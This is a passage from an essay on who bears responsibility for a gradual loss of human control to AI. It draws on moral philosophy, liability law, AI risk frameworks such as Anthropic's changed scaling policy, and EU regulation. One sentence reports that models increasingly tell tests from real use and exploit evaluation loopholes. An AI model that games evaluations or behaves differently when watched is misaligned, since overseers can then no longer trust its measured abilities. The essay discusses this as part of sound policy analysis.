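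The most important difference may be how delay affects the people who have to choose. Delay makes cutting emissions more expensive, but a parliament in 2026 has as much legal power to close a coal plant as it had in 1989. In Kulveit's account of AI, delay weakens voters and officials, so a later generation might be unable to make even an expensive correction. Climate lock-in has a milder form of this problem, since industries that profit from delay can spend some of that money on preventing a change of course.

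Hindsight bias will also affect judgements about AI. The White House accord of September 2026 may look like a sensible first step if things go well, but if they go badly, someone will probably write that it was the moment when the world could have acted. Forecasters could make such claims easier to check by recording now how likely they think a binding limit on training is and how much difference they expect it to make, as the prediction market recorded the odds of an American climate law.

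## Responsibility when many people each contribute a little

Critics of *Losing Earth* wanted Rich to blame oil companies and politicians instead of human nature. They could point to these groups because a few people had unusual power. Blame is harder to assign when thousands of people each do a small part and no single refusal would have prevented the harm.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, but Thompson thought both answers distort what responsibility means. The first would make a minister answer for things nobody told her, and the second would make a clerk who objected as guilty as the colleague who gave the order.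 He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. Officials can dispute their causal role by saying "it would have happened anyway", their knowledge by saying "I didn't know", and their freedom by saying "I had no choice".

A 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart gives a stricter definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. The problem arises when people can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but can't reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. A worldwide loss of control to AI might not meet this definition. Chin and colleagues argued in 2026 that humanity has no central authority, and it makes little sense to blame a group that can't make decisions.

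An earlier paper by van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), *The Problem of Many Hands*, uses climate change as its example. Its looser definition, a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally troubling, would cover this case. Whether the gap is troubling depends on why people want to assign responsibility. Someone who wants to punish a past wrong may look for different people than someone who wants to prevent the next one.

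### Cause, fault and liability

People can be responsible for a harm in the sense that they caused it, that they deserve blame for it, or that a court can make them pay for it. Often only some of these apply. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused an injury but doesn't deserve blame for it, and a court might or might not order the driver to pay compensation.

When many people contribute to a harm, even deciding who caused it is difficult. *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, a 2016 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a test on which an act causes a harm only if the act was both necessary and sufficient for the harm. No driver's emissions pass that test for a future flood, but the test seems too strict. In his draft *What We Together Do* (1988), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two men who shoot him at the same moment.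 Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither man killed him. Katz argues that shoppers, too, can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it, and can therefore be complicit in it.

Courts have sometimes found ways around the problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard a case brought by women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. They couldn't show which company had made the pills. The court let them sue several manufacturers, with each owing damages in proportion to its market share. It could do this because the injury, the drug and the sellers were fairly easy to identify. A gradual loss of influence over one's government would be much harder to bring to court.

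The proposed European AI Liability Directive might have made some AI cases easier to prove. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

A person can also have a duty to fix something without deserving blame for it. Blomfield (2023) uses the term "remedial responsibility" for a special obligation to help remedy a problem, and says it might come from being at fault, having helped cause the problem, or having benefited from it. A company that dropped its human checks in good faith might therefore be blameless but still have a duty to help restore them, because it benefited from the savings.

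### Torturers and Sunday drivers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Then the torturers reorganise so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

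Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. He believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer still inflicts a large total of suffering in tiny portions. Because many people deny this, he relies instead on the argument that each torturer knowingly joins a group that together causes great suffering. Four years later, in his draft, he withdrew the appeal to what groups do together and said the mistake had been his. He now thought that considering the expected results of each person's own act is always enough.

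Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, reaches a very different conclusion about greenhouse gases. He goes through one moral principle after another and finds none that obliges an individual to emit less. His example is a Sunday afternoon drive in a gas-guzzling car, taken just for fun. He argues that climate change would be just as bad without the drive, and that solving it is the job of governments, so people should put their effort into getting governments to act.

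A manager who automates one department is more like the driver than the torturer. The manager isn't trying to harm anyone, and the automation would be harmless if few others did the same. That is a reason to blame the manager less, but it doesn't settle whether the manager's choice matters.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose a disaster will do 1,000 units of harm once enough companies have dropped their human checks, and one company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it by dropping its own. The expected harm of dropping them is one thousandth of 1,000 units, or 1 unit. Unless dropping them does more than 1 unit of good, the company should keep them, even though doing so will almost certainly make no difference.

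Kagan (2011) develops this argument with chickens in *Do I Make a Difference?*. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the harm bigger in the same proportion.

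Kagan then points out that the customer whose purchase triggers an order is not necessarily pivotal. If the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if he had sold 66. No customer was pivotal, not even the fiftieth, whose purchase triggered the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. If he sells exactly 50, all 50 customers were pivotal. A search for the one company that made the difference could therefore fail because there was no such company or because there were many.

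*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) shows how this calculation can fail when a system has slack. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra T-shirts to be printed, or one on average. But the buyer knows that sales are never close to 18,000. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people will buy is about 1 in 80 billion, so each purchase causes about 0.00000006 extra T-shirts on average.

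That tiny figure assumes that sales follow the bell curve. Suppose the buyer allows a 1% chance that something strange happens this month and sales land anywhere between zero and 40,000. The expected effect rises to about 0.00125 T-shirts, roughly 20,000 times as much but still far below one.

The same correction changes the answer for the company with human checks:

| What the company knows | Chance of triggering the disaster | Expected harm |
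|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the original odds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 unit |
| It is 99% sure that slack will absorb its choice | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 units |
| The trigger is somewhere in the next 50 choices | 1 in 50 | 20 units |

A company can therefore use slack as an excuse only if it has evidence of it. Budolfson emphasises that a buffer's reliability matters more than its size, and Richard's customers have years of sales figures. Nobody has comparable records of how much human oversight a society can safely lose. A company that claims plenty of slack remains should at least be able to describe it, for instance by showing that its staff could run the business for a month without AI. Other companies may be counting on the same slack.

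*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post replying to Budolfson, considers how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffer. If too few are willing, refusing together would be as pointless as refusing alone, and the fault lies with the people who won't join them. So if it would take 50 companies to keep AI under human control and only ten are willing, the ten haven't failed by their own standards.

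The philosopher Julia Nefsky has doubts about relying on expected harm at all. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her objection that the chance of making a difference, or the difference itself, is often extremely small. Parfit's book has a good answer about small chances. If nuclear engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily risk from each component, and there were many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe would soon happen. Companies that hand over thousands of decisions a day are in a similar position.

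There might also be no trigger. Kagan argues that there has to be one, even for the torturers, because a victim who says "no pain" at zero switches and "pain" at a thousand must change his answer somewhere. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* disagrees, describing harms with no sharp cutoff, where there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role. Loss of control could also lack a sharp cutoff. It is hard to believe that a company would lose control of its software because people checked 411 changes a month instead of 412.

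### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues, without relying on a trigger, that a contribution can help even if it won't make a difference, as long as it isn't superfluous. In her example, adapted from Parfit, 10,000 people each have a pint of water, and whatever they pour into a cart will be shared among 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop. Adding a pint can help while it is still possible that the men will go thirsty because too few people gave.

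*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) contrasts a case where a cart is filled only if enough people each add a little with one where Bill Gates has a machine that will fill it anyway. Nefsky calls a case open if the outcome still depends on what people do, and closed if it doesn't. When many companies each contribute a little to the loss of control, asking whether the outcome is still open may be more useful than asking which company was pivotal. A company that keeps its checks while human control is still in question can help to preserve that control, even if no one could ever show that those checks were decisive.

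The checks do have to work, though. Nefsky also describes a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. If the money already in the machine buys a whole number of bars, someone who adds a quarter joins the effort to feed two starving hikers but doesn't get them any more food. Similarly, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it takes part in the checking but contributes about as little to it.

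### Blaming the company

If no employee seems to be at fault, the company itself may be. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organised group can be an agent with its own judgements. Pettit's best-known example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no court convicted anyone of manslaughter.

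In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI system to settle claims, and people review its decisions. Its rivals have dropped human review, as the boards in Critch's story dropped their check-ins. The insurer's three directors agree to drop review only if keeping it would lose the company too many customers and the system is accurate enough to work alone.

| Director | Would review cost too many customers? | Is the system accurate enough? | Drop the review? |
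|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance director | Yes | No | No |
| Operations director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two questions and act on the answers, the insurer drops human review even though two of the three think it should stay. List and Pettit use votes like this one to show that a group's judgement can't always be inferred from its members' opinions. They consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The insurer meets all three conditions. None of them requires it to control the whole industry, so it can deserve blame for how it treats its own customers even if its choice doesn't determine what happens to other companies' customers.

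Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report that Pettit sees a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible but no member is. They think he concludes too quickly that no member is responsible. They distinguish a void, where no individual is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility at the insurer seems fragmented. The chair and the finance director are responsible for the claim about customers, the chair and the operations director for the claim about accuracy, and all three for accepting a result that most of them opposed.

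In his 1988 draft, Parfit went further and wrote that only individuals make decisions or deserve blame. Even if he is right, there are practical reasons to act against the company. A regulator can order an insurer to restore human review, which no director could do alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises a worry about fairness to members who did nothing wrong. A large fine would hurt clerks and pension savers too, so the order to restore review seems better targeted.

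### Duties shared by everyone involved

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who can't find an affordable flat near her work and is about to become homeless. The landlords and agents Sandy deals with have treated her decently and broken no law. Young thought that looking for a culprit would miss the problem. In her social connection model, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a duty to change them, mostly by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

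Applied to the insurer, the model assigns duties well beyond its boardroom:

- **Power:** The board can restore its own review, but a regulator can require review from every insurer, and a reinsurer could make it a condition of cover.
- **Privilege:** Executives and shareholders have gained from lower costs and can afford to give some of that up.
- **Interest:** Customers with rejected claims want review back more than anyone, and they know where the system goes wrong. Young gives victims a share of the work, though not of the blame.
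- **Collective ability:** A trade association, a claims handlers' union or a pension fund with shares in every insurer already has the means to organise people.

On List and Pettit's approach, we judge whether this company did wrong. On Young's approach, the board could restore review in its own offices and still have more to do, because claimants elsewhere would be no better off.

Young's model gives everyone a duty to act but no way to tell when they have done enough. Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to Young's book, asking why others shouldn't blame people who had a duty to change things and ignored it for years. Her objection seems right, and it makes the model more demanding. A reinsurer that did nothing wrong when the industry automated could be at fault five years later for never having used its influence.

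### "Competition forced us"

The insurer's directors will probably say that competition forced them to drop review. They may mean that the harm would have happened anyway, because customers would have gone to cheaper rivals, or that keeping review would have required a greater sacrifice than anyone could fairly ask of them.

Nefsky discusses the first excuse using Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research. If George declines, someone with fewer scruples will take it. Many people think he still has a strong moral reason to refuse, even if the outcome is already settled. Companies also tend to be harder to replace than George, since a rival may serve their customers later or at a higher price. The excuse can also become true because people believe it. As in the mouse experiment, people refuse less often when they doubt that their choice will decide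 the outcome. If 50 insurers drop review because each expects the other 49 to do so, all 50 will have predicted correctly.

English law on duress suggests when "I had no choice" should count as an excuse. The defendant must have faced a threat of death or serious injury with no reasonable way out. Someone who voluntarily joined a criminal gang, and should have foreseen that its members might threaten them, loses the defence. Duress is never a defence to murder. A company that fears losing customers faces a much milder threat, but the same questions apply: how bad the loss would have been, whether the company had another way out, and whether it helped to create the pressure.

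An insurer has a fairly good excuse for giving in to pressure if resisting would have bankrupted it within a year, but a poor one if resisting would only have slowed its growth slightly. In either case, the excuse covers only what the pressure required. It might justify reviewing fewer claims, but it wouldn't justify hiding the change from customers.

A company can't credibly blame competition for dropping human review if it lobbied against rules that would have made its rivals keep it too. It might reasonably oppose a rule that is badly written or that foreign rivals could ignore, but we would then expect it to propose a better one.

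It also fails if the company could have sought an agreement and didn't try. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, argues that a lone sacrifice is merely quixotic without a public guarantee that others will make it too. He cites the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who thought the solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". This is a decent excuse for not acting alone, but it is also a reason to ask for the guarantee, and asking takes little effort. Competition law may prevent insurers from making the agreement themselves, but American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, so the directors could have done that instead.

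Investigators could often tell whether pressure from other companies was a good excuse by reading the board's minutes and the company's letters to regulators. If the directors offered to keep human review as long as other companies did too, and asked for a rule when the others refused, they had tried to remove the pressure they were under. If the minutes discussed only the savings, the pressure was just a convenient explanation.

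### Who would be left to judge

To hold anyone to account, somebody has to find out what happened, have the authority to act on it, and be independent enough to use that authority. Gradual disempowerment could weaken all three conditions. In Critch's production web, regulators lose the records they need to trace what happened, and Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to come under AI companies' influence. Courts might still operate but have no witness who understands how the system reached its decision.

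Even when many people each contributed a little to a harm, people might still find someone to punish. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands. A company that keeps a reviewer in name only will have an employee to blame, though the reviewer may add little safety.

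Holding a group responsible could become pointless in a similar way. A company run almost entirely by AI might still face choices, judge them and control what it does, so it could meet List and Pettit's conditions. A court could fine it, but fines work because the people who own or run a company dislike losing money and can change how it behaves. By the end of Critch's story, the directors can no longer change how their companies behave. Young's model has the same weakness because it relies on people who can still change institutions, at least by acting together.

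If the loss of control were permanent, there would also be no trial afterwards, and companies that expect this have little reason to fear being held liable for it. Liability would therefore have to apply to smaller, earlier harms, such as a wrongly rejected insurance claim, while the customer can still find a lawyer, the lawyer can still get the records, and a judge can still order the insurer to have a person review the claim.

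## Preparation in advance as the place of choice

Courts can hold a company liable only if the law already exists and the company has kept records. Many other measures that might stop a slow loss of control also have to be in place before anyone needs them, so some writers think the real choice comes early, while the danger is still hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made this point in 2002. He thought a gradual decline could take a long time, but that "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" leading to it. In his second essay, Amodei writes that he thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

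If this is right, the people who matter most are often those who decide which options others will have later. A minister in 2035 can't bring back human review if nobody has trained any reviewers, or rely on a treaty if nobody knows how to check the other side's compliance.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could have recommended almost anything, but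 it had no way to foresee that cars would contribute to smog and the growth of suburbs.

Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve this. He advised people to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The 2025 edition warned that if AI's abilities suddenly leapt ahead, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

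In Collingridge's dilemma, people who wait at least learn what the problem is, but with AI they may not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In Kulveit's account, people who wait may also lose the power to act.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues take a middle course. They think that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm could be severe. They work on some risks now and defer others, which they expect to foresee in time if safety research speeds up along with AI progress. This expectation is reasonable for a specific ability that researchers can test for, such as hacking, but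 it is harder to rely on for gradual disempowerment, because no test of a single model would show it.

### Four kinds of preparation

People can prepare by measuring what is happening, keeping the ability to work without AI, making agreements possible, and binding themselves in advance.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators to measure human influence. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content humans still create. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and whether voting still affects what governments do.

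Most of these indicators are still ideas. Kulveit and colleagues say they often have no reference point outside the system to measure against, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that takes over their influence. But labour's share of the American economy has a long record, and it has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Suppose it normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, and AI starts to lower it by half a point a year. Statisticians would need about six yearly figures to distinguish the decline from ordinary variation. By then the share would have fallen only to about 57.5%, and workers would still have most of their bargaining power. If the transition took three years, though, yearly figures would be nearly useless.

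An indicator can also become a bad proxy. If a government rewarded companies for having humans make decisions, the companies could have an employee sign whatever the AI proposed.

The ability to work without AI needs testing too, since a plan that nobody has tried may fail. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, offers a partial model. If an outside technology supplier supports a critical function, the firm must make and test a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business. This requirement can cover AI that a bank buys as a service, but the bank could comply by switching to another company's AI. To protect human control, regulators would have to require some firms to show that their staff could do the work without AI, even if slowly.

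Skills are easier to restore while someone can still teach them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because people worried about attacks on GPS.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI chips include a secure processor in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would check that the chip was following agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, so governments could verify one another's compliance with an agreement without seeing one another's code. In 2025 this was still only a design. It would be easiest to build into chips before they are sold. Companies would have to refit chips they had already installed, or accept some other kind of inspection.

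Finally, developers can bind themselves with if-then commitments, which Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be dangerous can agree to this, because they expect the condition will never be met.

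Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. The 2025 edition of the report suggests that such frameworks could ease the evidence dilemma and describes two versions. In one, new evidence of danger triggers the safeguards, while in the other the developer has to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Ambiguous evidence prevents a release only in the second version, which is the one B asks for in Karnofsky's dialogue.

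### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. The table shows the main changes, as GovAI describes them.

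| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if Anthropic couldn't keep the risk acceptable | No such promise |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Argument that AI able to automate research is safe | Required once AI could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
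| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Also an overall risk report every 3–6 months and a roadmap of goals |

Anthropic (2026) explains that it had trouble telling whether a model had met the "if", which is the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. Longer laboratory studies didn't resolve this uncertainty, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty made its case weak, and the American government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also concluded that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

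GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This problem could affect any if-then commitment in which the company that pays for the safeguards also judges whether it needs them. An outside evaluator would have less reason to overlook a crossed threshold, provided the company couldn't easily replace that evaluator.

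The promise had never been absolute. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for making the promise seem binding. A commenter on the same post said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

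thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates the company's honesty about the change but objects that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can rewrite it at any time. By July, the policy had already reached version 3.4.

GovAI's writers were also rather negative at first, but changed their minds because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because a pause under the old pledge would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report that finds unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway probably wouldn't alarm people as much.

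The policy's commitments failed where keeping them might have meant falling behind competitors, but the less demanding ones held up. Anthropic has kept its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also met one of its new goals almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards.

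Anthropic paused nine months after dropping the pledge, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), so a company can hold back without a promise. But rivals could have planned around a promise in advance, whereas they learned of this pause only when Anthropic chose to announce it. In the models of racing, a firm may stop only if it expects the other to stop too, so a promise that others believe can be valuable even if the company never has to act on it.

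### Laws that start later

A legislature can bind companies more firmly than they can bind themselves, but it can also change the law later. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The software company in He's study lacked something close to this, though the Act's high-risk rules wouldn't normally cover code review.

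Many of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a fair reason, since a company can't easily comply with a standard that doesn't exist. But the delay for uses such as hiring is 16 months, which is longer than the roughly ten months in which human review at He's company declined sharply.

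The delay still shows an advantage of legislating early. The duties would otherwise have begun automatically, so anyone who wanted to postpone them had to win the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Without the AI Act, supporters of human oversight would have needed that agreement. A law passed in advance can therefore make human checks harder to drop, though it can't guarantee they will survive.

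Illinois has an AI audit law that starts in 2028. Companies may release several generations of models before then, but auditors also need time to prepare. GovAI reports that Anthropic considered it infeasible to get broader outside review of its risk reports because no well-established organisations existed to do it. A date set in law gives such organisations a reason to hire and train people, as long as they believe the legislature won't move it.

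### The case for working downstream

Chin thinks much of the work on gradual loss of control has to happen after development, and his example gives a reason to doubt that developers can do most of it beforehand. In the example, widely useful AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need, and society is responsible for making sure they can. Chin accepts the usual principle that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should do so, which favours action by developers. But he calls this focus on developers "necessary but insufficient" and also wants measures in politics and in the companies that use AI.

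Chin uses "downstream" to mean further from the developer, which doesn't have to mean later. A parliament could set up an income scheme before AI displaces many workers, and before buying an AI system, a hospital could choose which decisions its doctors will keep. His argument is a good objection to relying on AI companies, but not to preparing early.

A stronger objection to early action is that early rules may aim at the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal was organised mainly around particular uses of AI, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Davidson's view that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait also has some force here, since people will know more later. Even Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies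 will try harder to get round limits that rule out more valuable opportunities.

The case for waiting is stronger when a mistake would do more harm. A statistics office that develops a useless indicator has wasted some money, but a country that bans the wrong kind of AI may lose real benefits and create an industry with an interest in keeping the ban. There is therefore little reason to delay measurement and training, and more reason to delay detailed rules that would be hard to repeal. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that people can correct.

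### Whether early choices are easier

Preparation also has many contributors, so moving the choice earlier could repeat the original problem. No single statistics office, standards body or laboratory is likely to decide the outcome, and each can wait for another to start.

For research, though, one success may be enough. Suppose eight laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of finding a reliable way to verify a pause. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, and the others can then use its method. If safety instead requires all eight to hold back, and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 15,000. Adding laboratories therefore makes it more likely that one finds a method, but less likely that all of them hold back. Someone still has to pay for the research, and governments have to want to use it.

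Agreements and binding promises don't have this advantage, because their value depends on who joins. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 is a good test. GovAI lists three options the company had: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. An identifiable company had alternatives and knew roughly what was at stake, but keeping the pledge wouldn't have stopped its competitors. Anthropic's position resembled A's in Karnofsky's dialogue, though Anthropic made its decision before any catastrophe.

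Preparation also rarely has a deadline. As with cutting emissions, each year's delay may seem acceptable. Companies and governments can set their own deadlines, but they can usually move them too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes one self-imposed deadline, from an October roadmap in which Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

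Some tasks do have deadlines, even if nobody announces them. An experienced claims reviewer can train a successor only before leaving the profession. A statistics office that starts counting in 2030 will struggle to find out how many corporate decisions people still made in 2026, because many companies won't have recorded whether a person or an AI made them.
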